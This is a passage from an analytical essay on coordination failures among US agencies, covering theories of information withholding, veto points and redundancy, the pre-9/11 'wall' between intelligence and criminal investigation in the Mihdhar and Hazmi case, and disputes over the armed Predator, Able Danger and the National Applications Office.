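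With these values, the state wants the agency to share any report with more than a 5% chance of mattering, but the agency shares only those with more than a 25% chance. To get the 10% report released, someone would have to raise the agency's reward from 20 to above 50, cut its cost below 2, or make it expect a penalty of more than 3 for withholding, and permission to share does none of these by itself.

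Agencies may fail to share information even when they are not acting selfishly. Sales accepts that they sometimes have compelling reasons to protect a source. Garicano and Rayo add that people who want to cooperate still have limited time and cannot always make themselves understood, especially when two organisations have developed different professional languages. Better rewards will do little to help an analyst share information if she cannot tell which of her reports a customs officer would find useful.

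Withholding may not be the norm. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of American agencies, notes that most of their joint policymaking is voluntary, with no order from Congress or the president. But much of that cooperation concerns ordinary regulation, where agencies do not have to protect informants. Sales also calls his conclusions tentative because so much about intelligence sharing is secret. McKee objects that people compete for promotion and resources within one agency just as they do between several. If so, withholding could continue after a merger, along with some of what looks like a coordination gap.

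### Needing everyone's agreement

American law often gives several agencies a part in the same field. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) distinguishes four such arrangements. Two agencies may have essentially the same function, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in enforcing competition law. Agencies may do the same kind of work on different products, as when the Food and Drug Administration regulates most food but the Agriculture Department regulates meat and poultry. Agencies with different missions may have to work together in the same place, as park managers, wildlife officials and immigration officers do at the border. Or the law may require several agencies to consent to a project, as it can when a company wants to run a power line across federal land.

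Dividing a field by product or industry tends to leave some tasks unassigned. Before 2010, five federal agencies supervised different parts of the American financial system. Critics complained that the rules overlapped and that some nonbank institutions escaped regulation altogether, while nobody dealt with the risks that new financial conglomerates posed to the whole system.

When every body must consent, any one of them can block joint action, and the chance of agreement falls quickly as more bodies are added. If six bodies decide independently and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to a project, all six will agree about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). With three bodies, the figure is 73%. For all six to agree 90% of the time, each would have to agree about 98% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a project that needs contributions from six bodies, even if none has a legal veto. Allison likewise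 thought that projects requiring several organizations to act together with great precision were unlikely to succeed.

Real decisions are seldom independent. If one minister tells all six bodies to cooperate, they will tend to agree or refuse together, and the chance that all six agree could come close to 90%. A body that dislikes the plan may also negotiate changes instead of refusing, in which case having so many vetoes delays or weakens the plan rather than stopping it.

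### Why the division survives

Zegart argues that legislators don't fix these arrangements because many agencies were never meant to work well. She quotes the political scientist Terry Moe: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." A company's founders want it to succeed, but an American agency is usually created over the objections of politicians who lost the vote. Those politicians still have enough influence to burden it with awkward structures and rules.

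Freeman and Rossi describe a less hostile kind of bargain. The House, the Senate and the president might want different balances between clean air and protection for established car makers. One existing agency would set rules too strict for some of them, and another would set rules too lax for others. Splitting the power between the two agencies may produce an outcome that all three prefer to doing nothing. Congressional committees also have an interest in such divisions, because each wants a role for the agency it oversees. Other divisions arise by accident, as lawmakers add new duties to old ones over decades until the result is something nobody would have voted for as a whole.

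Freeman and Rossi point out that how a division arose affects the chance of repairing it. Members of Congress may welcome help in coordinating agencies that overlap by accident, but they will resist changes to an arrangement that benefits their constituents. The origin is not always clear. The Computer Security Act of 1987 was arguably a bargain between rival camps, but it also kept an intelligence agency from controlling civilian data, a limit that many people would defend on principle.

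### Overlap as insurance

Peters's point about redundant sensors is part of an older, more general argument. The political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy in government in a 1969 article. The main argument for redundancy is that a second agency protects against the failure of the first. If two watchers each independently miss 30% of smuggling ships, both will miss the same ship only 9% of the time. In Freeman and Rossi's example of an offshore oil rig, a Coast Guard inspection may still find a fault if the agency that regulates drilling fails to enforce its safety standards.

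The 9% figure depends heavily on the two watchers missing ships independently. Suppose that both rely on one satellite, which fails to show 20% of the ships, and that each overlooks an eighth of the ships it does show. Each watcher still misses 30%, but about 21% of the ships now escape both. Shared sources can also create false confidence. McKee points out that an estimate can look more precise than it is if analysts count repeats of the same observations as new data.

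The watchers may also rely on each other. If each grows careless because the other is on duty, and its miss rate rises from 30% to 55%, the pair together will miss about 30%, the same as one careful watcher alone, though the state pays for two. This may be common. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that when lawmakers give two agencies the same job, one of them usually abdicates. Competition doesn't reliably eliminate the weaker watcher either, since, as Zegart notes, intelligence agencies rarely fear going out of business.

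Landau's insurance also requires that either watcher can raise the alarm and get a response. If the state acts only when both agree, two watchers who each spot 70% of ships will trigger a search for only 49% of them. Whether the second agency is a safeguard or an obstacle therefore depends on the decision rule. A government may reasonably accept the missed ships where a false alarm could start a war. Wilson thought there were good and bad redundancies, and Freeman and Rossi comment that it is hard to tell them apart.

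### Betts's objection

Richard Betts calls intelligence failure "political and psychological more often than organizational" (quoted in Kitchens, *Crisis And Intelligence*). Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argues that organisational reforms cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and the reforms weaken over time.

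One of his examples is the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973. The Israeli command had thought an attack more likely that May than it did in October. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was wrong in May and lost credibility with the intelligence officers he was arguing against. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues, and merging Israel's agencies would not have restored his credibility.

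Betts later took a similar view of the 2002 American estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to a review of his later book in The American Interest (2007), he thought the analysts had reached the proper conclusion from the available evidence, and that the greater failure was in collecting evidence. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of the same book, stresses that reforms involve trade-offs, such as between sharing information and keeping it secure.

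Part of the reply to Betts is that dividing work between agencies can itself make evidence ambiguous. In the container example, each agency sees a 2% chance of guilt because the other agency has the rest of the evidence. The example also gives Betts some support, since even a warning based on the pooled evidence would be wrong about seven times in ten. Zegart answers that organizational structure can distort a warning even when every analyst is honest and every report is accurate. The example of the nine analysts shows that this is possible, but because the case is invented, it cannot show how often such distortion occurs.

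McKee agrees with Betts that the problem starts with senior officials, but thinks it is organisational as well as psychological because the officials' beliefs shape the organisation's work. In McKee's account, senior officials decide which threats deserve a budget, and analysts who want promotion learn to collect and interpret data that fit their superiors' theory.

Betts argues convincingly that some surprises will always get through, and that a leader with all the facts may still misjudge them. But his argument is about warning and analysis, so it is much weaker where everyone can see what needs doing, as when the FBI declined drug cases or when one of six agencies refuses consent.

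### What to look for in real cases

Several of these explanations can be true of the same event, so the most informative cases are those where their predictions differ. If a leader had the decisive facts in one place and ignored them, the case supports Betts over Garicano and Posner. If the facts would have met the threshold for action but never came together, it supports Garicano and Posner over Betts. Besides the problem of hindsight, Garicano and Rayo warn that organisations that fail may differ from the rest in other ways. Case histories can show that a mechanism operated, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

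| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining (Allison) | Officials know of the problem, take the positions their posts would suggest, and lose time or settle for a compromise | Officials take positions that cut across their agencies' interests |
| Autonomy (Wilson) | Agencies claim work near their central task and decline other work, even when the law allows it | An agency readily accepts a risky and unfamiliar task |
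| Founding compromises (Zegart) | The gap goes back to a concession in the founding law and outlasts repeated complaints | The gap arose later, or lawmakers closed it quickly |
| Incentives and communication costs (Garicano and Posner) | Agencies withhold or delay useful reports, and share more when the rewards or costs change | Agencies shared promptly, and the recipients did nothing |
| Shared powers (Freeman and Rossi) | Failures cluster where many bodies must consent or where no agency covers the whole field | The number of bodies involved makes no difference |
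| Redundancy (Landau) | A second agency with its own sources catches what the first missed | Both agencies miss the same thing for the same reason |
| Ambiguity and leaders' beliefs (Betts) | Leaders saw the main facts together and dismissed them, or the pooled evidence was still weak | The combined facts were clear, but nobody in authority saw them together |

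## What did the separation of intelligence from criminal investigation do before 11 September 2001?

The CIA first noticed Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers, twenty months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. People often blame the failure to stop them on "the wall", the rules and habits that kept intelligence work apart from criminal investigation. The evidence supports this explanation fairly well for the last three months before the attacks, but hardly at all for the previous seventeen.

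Most of the evidence comes from two inquiries. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its final report, follows the case across the government through the summer of 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) concentrates on the FBI. The inspector general had no authority over the CIA and depended on it for documents. The inspectors learned of a crucial one, a draft message about Mihdhar's visa, only in February 2004, when they noticed its title on a list. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) separately examined that agency's staff.

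### How the wall grew

The separation, known as "the wall", grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that requires court orders for most national security wiretaps in the United States. To get an order from the FISA court, the FBI must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a terrorist group can count as a foreign power. Unlike a criminal warrant, a FISA order does not require the FBI to connect the target to a crime. An investigator without enough evidence for a criminal warrant might therefore be tempted to get a FISA order and use the results at trial.

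To prevent this, judges asked whether the "primary purpose" of the surveillance was foreign intelligence. The test came from a 1980 appeal about surveillance that predated the act. If prosecutors had taken charge of an intelligence investigation, a court might exclude the evidence or refuse the next order. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General explains that prosecutors in the 1980s could therefore advise on intelligence cases but not control them, and that the department had no formal written rules about this.

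That changed after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA employee, for espionage in 1994. Richard Scruggs headed the Justice Department office that takes FISA applications to the court. He feared that frequent contact between FBI agents and prosecutors had put the Ames case at risk, so he proposed a "Chinese Wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations, with his own office deciding when agents could consult prosecutors. The FBI and the department's Criminal Division objected. The department's legal advisers found that courts had so far deferred greatly to the government in such cases, but they saw few clear rules.

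Attorney General Janet Reno issued compromise procedures in July 1995. They denied Scruggs's office sole control and required the FBI to notify the Criminal Division whenever facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could give advice that kept a prosecution possible, but they could not instruct the FBI on running, continuing or expanding FISA surveillance. The procedures did not cover contact between FBI agents.

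Practice soon became much stricter. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, Scruggs's office made itself the sole gatekeeper anyway, by threatening to stop presenting the FBI's applications to the court. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". Between 1995 and 1997 the FBI began separating its criminal agents from its intelligence agents, even within the same squad. Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share any FISA material with criminal investigators, and later that they could not share any intelligence at all. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that information was not being shared as intended under the procedures. In late 2000 a working group drafted corrections for Reno, but the offices involved could not agree on what advice prosecutors could give, and she never signed them.

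The FISA court then tightened the rules itself. In autumn 2000 the Justice Department admitted errors in about 100 applications. Many had assured the court that the FBI's New York office kept its criminal and intelligence teams apart, but the agents had worked on each other's cases. The court began to require anyone at the FBI who read FISA material to sign a certificate acknowledging that only the court could approve passing it to criminal investigators. To avoid the delay of checking each report for FISA material, the NSA put a warning on all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI. Criminal investigators could not see them without prior approval unless there was a direct threat to life. In March 2001, as Baker recounts in *Skating on Stilts*, the court barred an FBI agent by name from appearing before it. A former FBI unit chief told the inspector general that employees began to fear they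 would lose their jobs if any intelligence reached criminal investigators.

### From Kuala Lumpur to California

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. They indicated that members of an "operational cadre", including people named Khalid and Nawaf, would travel to Kuala Lumpur. The NSA could have found Nawaf's surname, al-Hazmi, in its own database, and the State Department could then have found that he held a US visa. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and nobody asked it to identify him, according to *Three 9/11 Hijackers*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement. No law prevented the agencies from identifying Nawaf, but none of them had been assigned the task.

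The CIA had more success with Khalid. It identified him as Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a visa allowing repeated entry to the United States. He had named New York as his destination. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a message giving the FBI these details. That afternoon a CIA desk officer added a note to hold it "for now" on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later, the same officer sent a cable stating that the FBI already had the travel documents. Neither inquiry found good evidence that it did. The agent later asked whether he should rewrite the message, and the inspector general found no reply.

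Nobody has explained the hold. Everyone the inspectors interviewed, including the agent who wrote the message, said they did not remember it. A legal obstacle is unlikely, because the unit sent more than 1,000 such messages between July 1999 and September 2001, most of them to the FBI. All four FBI employees then working in the unit opened either the draft or a cable that mentioned the visa, but they had no authority to pass the information on without the CIA's permission, even by telephone. A CIA officer working at FBI headquarters told two FBI supervisors about the Malaysia meeting. He then emailed colleagues a detailed record of what he had told them, in case the FBI complained later, and that record does not mention a visa.

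On 8 January 2000, Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok, where the alert arrived too late for anyone to follow them. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors on 14 January that officials were still tracking the men, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was. The next day Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles. In March, officials in Bangkok told the CIA that Hazmi had flown there. One office noted that it had read the report "with interest", but the CIA did not tell the FBI about the flight.

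The CIA also did not submit either name to TIPOFF, the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists, although CIA headquarters had reminded its overseas posts in December 1999 to submit such names. The wall did not restrict these submissions, because they did not involve a prosecutor or a criminal investigator. The lapse looks like neglect, made worse by uncertainty over who was in charge. The head of the al-Qaeda unit recalls in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) that he did not think it was his job to direct what should be done.

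The two men settled in San Diego under their own names. The telephone directory listed Hazmi, and in May 2000 they rented rooms in the home of an FBI informant. Nobody had told the FBI to look for them. Mihdhar left the country in June, and Hazmi stayed.

### The photographs and the New York meeting

In October 2000, al-Qaeda bombed the American warship USS Cole in Yemen, killing 17 sailors, and FBI agents from New York began a criminal investigation. The following January, a joint CIA-FBI informant said he was 90% certain that a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. The identification tied Mihdhar to a senior terrorist, but the CIA neither renewed its search for Mihdhar nor told the FBI.

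The FBI agent who worked with the informant did not speak his language, and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the FBI agent could not see. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that the FBI had known about the identification from the beginning, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that it had not. The Commission presents the episode as a case in which information was not shared despite goodwill on both sides, which suggests that rivalry does not explain every such failure.

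In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI reread the old cables, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. He decided that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not suggest to his FBI counterpart that the men might be in the United States.

The wall first made a difference on 11 June 2001, when an analyst from FBI headquarters and a CIA analyst met the Cole investigators in New York. The FBI analyst showed the investigators photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why anyone had been following these people. She had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to the suspected facility in the Middle East, which the investigators knew from an earlier bombing case. But the reports carried the NSA's warning, so she did not share their contents. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad's presence at the Kuala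 Lumpur meeting. He volunteered none of this, and later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The wall therefore explains only the FBI analyst's silence. Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

### The search of August 2001

The CIA official who had reread the cables asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to review the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time, and she finally put the facts together. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight. The next day, immigration officials told her and the headquarters analyst that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were on the TIPOFF list by 24 August.

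On 28 August the headquarters analyst asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar. She marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. When one of the Cole investigators wanted to take part, she told him the wall excluded criminal agents from the search, and she thought he had to destroy his copy of her request. She said the FBI's national security lawyers agreed that only intelligence agents could look for Mihdhar, and the investigator wrote back that "someday someone will die".

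The Commission found that everyone involved was "confused about the rules". The FBI could have looked for Mihdhar under its existing criminal case on the Cole, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with the investigator. Instead, the search went to one intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York records and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form, and sent a request to Los Angeles on 11 September.

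### How much the wall explains

The Commission listed ten missed "operational opportunities" but did not rate how much the wall contributed to each, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on both inquiries.

| Date | Missed opportunity | Part played by the wall |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | The CIA did not watchlist Mihdhar or tell the FBI about his visa | None |
| January 2000 | The CIA made no plan to track the men to Bangkok and beyond | None |
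| March 2000 | The CIA did not watchlist Hazmi or tell the FBI about his visa and flight | None |
| January 2001 | The CIA did not tell the FBI that Khallad had been in Kuala Lumpur | None |
| May 2001 | A CIA official reread the cables but did not alert the FBI | None |
| June 2001 | CIA and FBI officials did not tell the Cole investigators all they knew | Some |
| August 2001 | The FBI gave the search for the two men too few people and too little priority | Large, through a misreading of the rules |
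| August 2001 | FBI headquarters did not see the importance of Zacarias Moussaoui's flight training | Some |
| August 2001 | The CIA did not connect its reports on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks | None |
| August 2001 | Neither agency connected Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui to that summer's warnings | Little |

Moussaoui was a French citizen whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school aroused suspicion. Immigration officers arrested him in August 2001 for overstaying his visa, and FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search his laptop. FBI headquarters would not seek a FISA order because it did not think the evidence tied him to a foreign power. The agents could have asked a prosecutor for a criminal warrant, but many in the FBI believed this would spoil a later FISA application. Agents also doubted that they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant, so the wall only partly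 explains why they did not seek one.

The inspector general, Glenn Fine, counted five opportunities for the FBI to learn about Mihdhar and Hazmi: the first reports in January 2000, their stay in San Diego, the identification of Khallad, the discussions of May and June 2001, and the August search. He called the FBI's performance "a significant failure", the Spokesman-Review reported. Some of the weaknesses had little to do with any rule. The FBI did not record what the CIA told it about the Malaysia meeting in any searchable system. FBI employees at the CIA also understood their job differently, and while one tried to read every cable that reached the Bin Laden unit, another, who arrived later, did not think that was his role.

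The wall features in the popular account partly because of politics. John Ashcroft, the attorney general in 2001, publicised a 1995 memo on the wall by Jamie Gorelick, who had been Reno's deputy and by then sat on the Commission. A writer in National Review accused the Commission of covering for her. Taylor, in *9/11*, puts more of the blame on the courts, whose rulings left agents open to accusations of misusing FISA even when they had acted properly. Taylor is probably right that the 1995 procedures addressed a real legal concern, and the FISA court's later demands did make sharing harder. But neither argument explains why the CIA held back the visa message in January 2000.

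Only some of the failures in this case can be clearly attributed to the division between agencies, judging by what a single body with all the facts and powers would have done. By March 2000 the CIA alone knew about the meeting, the visa and the flight, and it could have submitted both names to the watchlist. A merged agency with the same overworked staff might also have neglected to do this, so the lapse was at least partly poor management. The Cole investigators' ignorance was a much clearer coordination failure. They had the skill and motive to look for Mihdhar, and they asked good questions in June 2001, but people in the same room withheld the answers. Some of this information was split within the FBI, even though it was supposed to be a single body.

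The events before the attacks give only modest support to Betts's view that leaders tend to dismiss good warnings. President George W. Bush received a briefing on 6 August titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", but it did not mention Mihdhar or Hazmi, and the FBI did not yet know they were in the country. The Commission found no sign that anyone above a deputy section chief in the FBI's Counterterrorism Division seriously discussed the search for the two men. Tenet heard about Moussaoui on 23 August, but the FBI's own acting director did not hear about him until the day of the attacks.

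### The change in the law

In October 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which allowed FISA surveillance if foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose", rather than "the purpose". The act also expressly allowed intelligence and criminal investigators to coordinate. In November, the FISA court nevertheless ordered the Justice Department to keep applying the 1995 procedures. The department replaced them in March 2002. In May, the court accepted the new rules on sharing information but refused to let prosecutors play a significant role in surveillance from start to finish.

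The government took the case to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had never heard an appeal. That court ruled in 2002 that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall. The court rejected both the 1995 procedures and the primary purpose test behind them, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General.

The ruling means that the legal danger was smaller than officials had feared, but they could not have known this in 1995, when other courts had been applying the test for years. The change also leaves defendants with less protection against the government using FISA orders to build ordinary prosecutions, which the old test discouraged.

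### The limits of hindsight

It is uncertain whether better handling of the case would have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought it unlikely that watchlisting alone would have done so, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. TIPOFF was also separate from the aviation authority's no-fly list, which had only 12 names, so adding the two men to TIPOFF in August did not keep them off a domestic flight. Finding them in less than three weeks would have taken luck as well as skill. If agents had found them, the authorities could have held both for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and detaining them might have derailed the plot. The Commission therefore rejected the claim by many FBI witnesses that agents could only have followed them onto the planes.

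Some of these judgements rely more on hindsight than others. The Commission's staff argued that it was fair to criticise the failures in January 2000, because al-Qaeda was then the government's top security priority and analysts considered the sources behind the Kuala Lumpur lead among the best they had. That reasoning justifies criticism of the failures to identify Nawaf and to send the visa message. It applies less well to the official who reread the cables in May 2001, when most of the specific warnings concerned threats overseas.

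Mihdhar and Hazmi were also only two of many suspects. In August 2001 the FBI had about 70 full investigations that it considered related to Bin Laden, so we cannot infer from this one case how often freer sharing would have exposed a plot and how often it would have sent agents after the wrong person.

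## Which joint projects were blocked, and on what grounds?

The agents investigating the Cole bombing lacked facts that other officials held. In four American projects between 2000 and 2012, the problem was blocked joint action: an armed drone, a military data-mining team, an office for sharing spy satellites, and a plan to scan private computer networks. For each, we need to know what officials proposed, which mission boundary came up, who could refuse, what happened next, and what the refusal protected. The last question matters because mission boundaries are sometimes meant to stop joint projects.

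### The armed Predator

In 2000 the US Navy had ships in the north Arabian Sea ready to fire missiles into Afghanistan, but nobody could reliably predict where Osama bin Laden would be when they landed. Military planners suggested using the Predator, a small unmanned Air Force aircraft that sent back video. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, helped turn the idea into a joint project of the CIA and the Pentagon.

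According to the 9/11 Commission, the two sides argued about who should pay until the White House imposed a split, with the CIA paying for a 60-day trial. The equipment was ready by mid-July, but officials were still settling legal questions, and the drone first flew over Afghanistan on 7 September. Ten of the fifteen trial missions succeeded. Twice, the drone filmed a tall man in white near Kandahar, and analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden.

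This Predator carried no weapon, so a sighting could at best have led to a strike from far away. In 2001 the Air Force was developing an armed version, which the CIA might fly on covert missions. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, thought the CIA should pay about $3 million for each aircraft it lost, and the CIA disagreed. George Tenet, the CIA's director, also doubted that he should be operating such a weapon. He asked who would be in the chain of command, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military control. When two of his senior officials said they would happily pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority.

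On 1 August 2001, a committee of deputy department heads concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator, because a strike in self-defence would not violate the ban on assassination in Executive Order 12333. The law was not the main obstacle, but the committee left cabinet-level officials to decide who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire. The Defense Department's representatives took no position on any of this.

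In July, Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, had told both sides to agree on costs by 1 August and to deploy drones capable of carrying weapons by 1 September. His superior, Condoleezza Rice, told the Commission that this failed and that she eventually had to step in herself. The CIA's deputy director questioned whether it made sense to spend the money before anyone had decided to fly an armed drone. Clarke was furious and asked Rice to make the CIA's leaders decide whether al-Qaeda was worth acting against.

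In the U-2 dispute of 1962, the CIA and the Air Force both wanted to fly the missions. In 2001, the CIA and the Pentagon each seemed content to let the other pay for the armed drone, and neither leadership pressed hard for the right to fire. Wilson's view that agencies avoid work far from their central task fits the CIA quite well, since Tenet called the armed drone "new ground", but it fits the Pentagon less well because firing missiles from aircraft is ordinary Air Force work.

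The Commission found that the quarrel had little effect on when the armed Predator, intended for use against bin Laden, would be ready. Its Hellfire missile had been designed to destroy tanks and needed a different warhead to kill people. In the version planned through mid-2001, the missile could not hit a moving vehicle. John Jumper, the general in charge, said he would be shocked if any project since the 1980s had gone faster. When the cabinet-level officials met on 4 September, they agreed that the armed drone was necessary but not ready, and Rice spoke of using it in the spring of 2002.

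The delay may have done more harm to reconnaissance. Clarke wanted the unarmed drones back over Afghanistan as soon as the weather allowed. Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, argued against this. The Taliban had already sent fighter aircraft after a Predator, and he warned that television footage of a wrecked one might end the programme before the armed version arrived. Officers on the Joint Staff agreed with him, and Rice and Hadley went along. Tenet did not tell the CIA to press ahead with reconnaissance flights until after the September meeting.

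A single agency that owned the drones might have made the same choice, because Black was worried about losing the programme, not about whose job it was. But the dispute over the cost of a crash also applied to these flights, and a single agency would have avoided it. It is also unclear whether more video would have led to a strike. In 2000 Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, had insisted that he would need both bin Laden's location and evidence that bin Laden would stay there.

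Tenet's hesitation had value because it protected a clear answer to who is responsible when the government kills someone. But officials could have settled that question in the spring, while the engineers were fixing the missile. If the engineers had finished sooner, the unanswered questions could easily have become the main cause of delay.

### Able Danger

In August 2005 the press reported claims by Anthony Shaffer, an Army Reserve officer who worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency. He said that a secret military project called Able Danger had identified Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, before the attacks, and that defence officials had stopped its staff from telling the FBI. If he was right, something like the wall had operated inside the military, with even worse results.

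The project began in October 1999, when Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the Special Operations Command for a plan against al-Qaeda's worldwide network. A core team of six to eight people set out to search large amounts of government data and public web pages for links between people and organisations, a technique known as data mining. Their first attempt, at a military analysis centre in Virginia, went badly. They then turned to the Land Information Warfare Activity, an Army intelligence unit with more advanced software.

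Shaffer said that in 2000 he had arranged three meetings between the Able Danger team's director, Colonel Robert Worthington, and the FBI's Bin Laden unit, and that the command's lawyers had forbidden Worthington to go. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Misconduct by Senior DoD Officials Concerning the Able Danger Program* (2006) found nobody who could confirm this. Shaffer said he had heard about the lawyers from Scott Phillpott, the Navy officer who ran the team's operations, but Phillpott denied telling him. Worthington denied that anyone had scheduled such meetings. Shaffer's deputy denied calling the FBI to set them up, and his friend at the FBI remembered only giving him a telephone number. The FBI searched its records for the names of the people involved and found nothing.

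The legal explanation was also doubtful. The Defense Department's regulation on information about Americans let its intelligence units share such information with law enforcement in certain circumstances, and the inspector general concluded that the rule would not have stopped the team from giving the FBI evidence of terrorist activity.

In a memo of 17 October 2000, Worthington wrote that he planned to visit the FBI late the following week. He later had no memory of this, and the inspectors could not establish whether the visit took place, though judging by the memo, nobody seems to have forbidden it. Phillpott recalled that in March 2000 he suggested contact with the FBI to General Geoffrey Lambert, who refused very rudely. Lambert did not remember the conversation. Phillpott first said that he had wanted to hand over a chart of al-Qaeda cells, then said that he had had nothing specific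 to share. He added that by September Lambert was working to coordinate with the FBI. The chart, which a contractor had made in May 1999, showed 53 known terrorists, many already in prison.

The evidence for the claim about Atta was also weak. *DoD Discusses Able Danger Findings* (Wood, 2005) describes an earlier departmental inquiry that interviewed 80 people. Besides Shaffer and Phillpott, three of them recalled a chart with a photograph of Atta or a reference to him, but nobody could find the chart. The inspector general later concluded that these memories were mistaken, partly because the witnesses contradicted one another and changed their accounts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Curt Weldon, the congressman who had championed the story, accused the inspector general of having "cherry-picked testimony".

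The inspector general belongs to the department that Shaffer was accusing, which is a reason for some suspicion. But evidence against the story of the cancelled meetings also came from the FBI and from Phillpott, who had no obvious motive to protect the lawyers and had himself said that he had seen Atta's picture. A legal ban on talking to the FBI very probably did not prevent anyone from catching Atta.

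Lawyers and commanders did hold up the project in another way. In 1999 the same Army unit had tested similar software on a different problem, foreign espionage against American industry. The results included unchecked charts suggesting links between Americans and foreign sources. "When you do link and node analysis, names just pop up," said Robert Noonan, the general whose command included the unit. Some members of Congress still took a keen interest in the charts, and Congress obtained about 30,000 pages of material by subpoena.

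Noonan did not want to repeat the experience with Able Danger, so in the spring of 2000 he limited the unit to training the team and said further help would need approval from the defence secretary's office. In April, Michael Lohr, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that the unit could gather private information about citizens into one huge database. He thought very senior officials should decide whether the department should have one. An analyst at the unit then deleted about 2.5 terabytes of data. The department's regulation allowed staff to keep information collected incidentally about Americans for only 90 days while deciding whether they had grounds to retain it.

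According to the inspector general, the withdrawal halted meaningful progress for about three months. The team moved to a contractor's site in Texas, where technical problems kept the system from working fully until about September. By then the lawyers had written rules on how the team could search for and keep information about Americans. Two inspections rated the team's compliance programme "Excellent", and staff said the rules helped them do their work. The team delivered its plan in January 2001. Worthington considered the project a complete success as a test of data mining but only "30 percent" successful at identifying al-Qaeda and its weaknesses.

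The inspector general thought Noonan's decision was reasonable, and it probably was. It protected people whom a coincidence in the data could have placed on a chart of suspected terrorists. Most of the delay was not strictly a coordination gap, because the command and the Army unit belonged to the same department and a merged team would have had to obey the same privacy rules. The avoidable mistake was to start collecting data before agreeing on how to handle it. Once the lawyers wrote proper rules, the privacy problem no longer stopped the work.

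### The National Applications Office

Since the 1960s, US civilian agencies have occasionally used American spy satellite images for mapping, disaster relief and environmental research, through a committee led by the US Geological Survey. In 2005 an independent study group concluded that this arrangement served scientists well, but that police and homeland security officials had no organised way to ask for the same information. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence chose the Department of Homeland Security to run a National Applications Office that would handle requests from all these users.

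Many in Congress were alarmed. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, complained at the hearing recorded in *Turning Spy Satellites on the Homeland* that the department had announced the office during the August recess. He said the department had never before planned to supply satellite images to state and local police. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Satellite Surveillance*, critics cited the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the limits in the agencies' own statutes. They also cited the Posse Comitatus Act, since the agencies that run these satellites and interpret their images are part of the Defense Department.

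Congress refused to fund the National Applications Office's operations until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the programme complied with all existing laws and GAO reviewed the certification. Congress therefore did not have to decide whether the critics were right about the law. The secretary certified the programme in April 2008, but GAO's *National Applications Office Certification Review* (2008) found that the department had not fully justified the certification.

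The main problem was law enforcement requests. The department had promised to refuse them until the agencies involved settled the legal questions, but it had not clearly distinguished law enforcement from homeland security. A sheriff who wanted pictures of a remote farm, for instance, might get a different answer depending on whether he called it a suspected drug laboratory or a possible bomb factory. The office also planned to have each customer describe in general terms, once a year, the information it expected to want. GAO worried that a vague description might later help an improper request get through. The department did not yet have specific safeguards against customers misusing the information or keeping it too long.

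GAO did think that checking each request individually was reasonable as long as the office excluded police work, and it found that the department had greatly improved its privacy assessment after talking to the auditors. The department replied that its definitions were already clear enough for the office to operate lawfully, but it promised to update its procedures and train its staff and customers.

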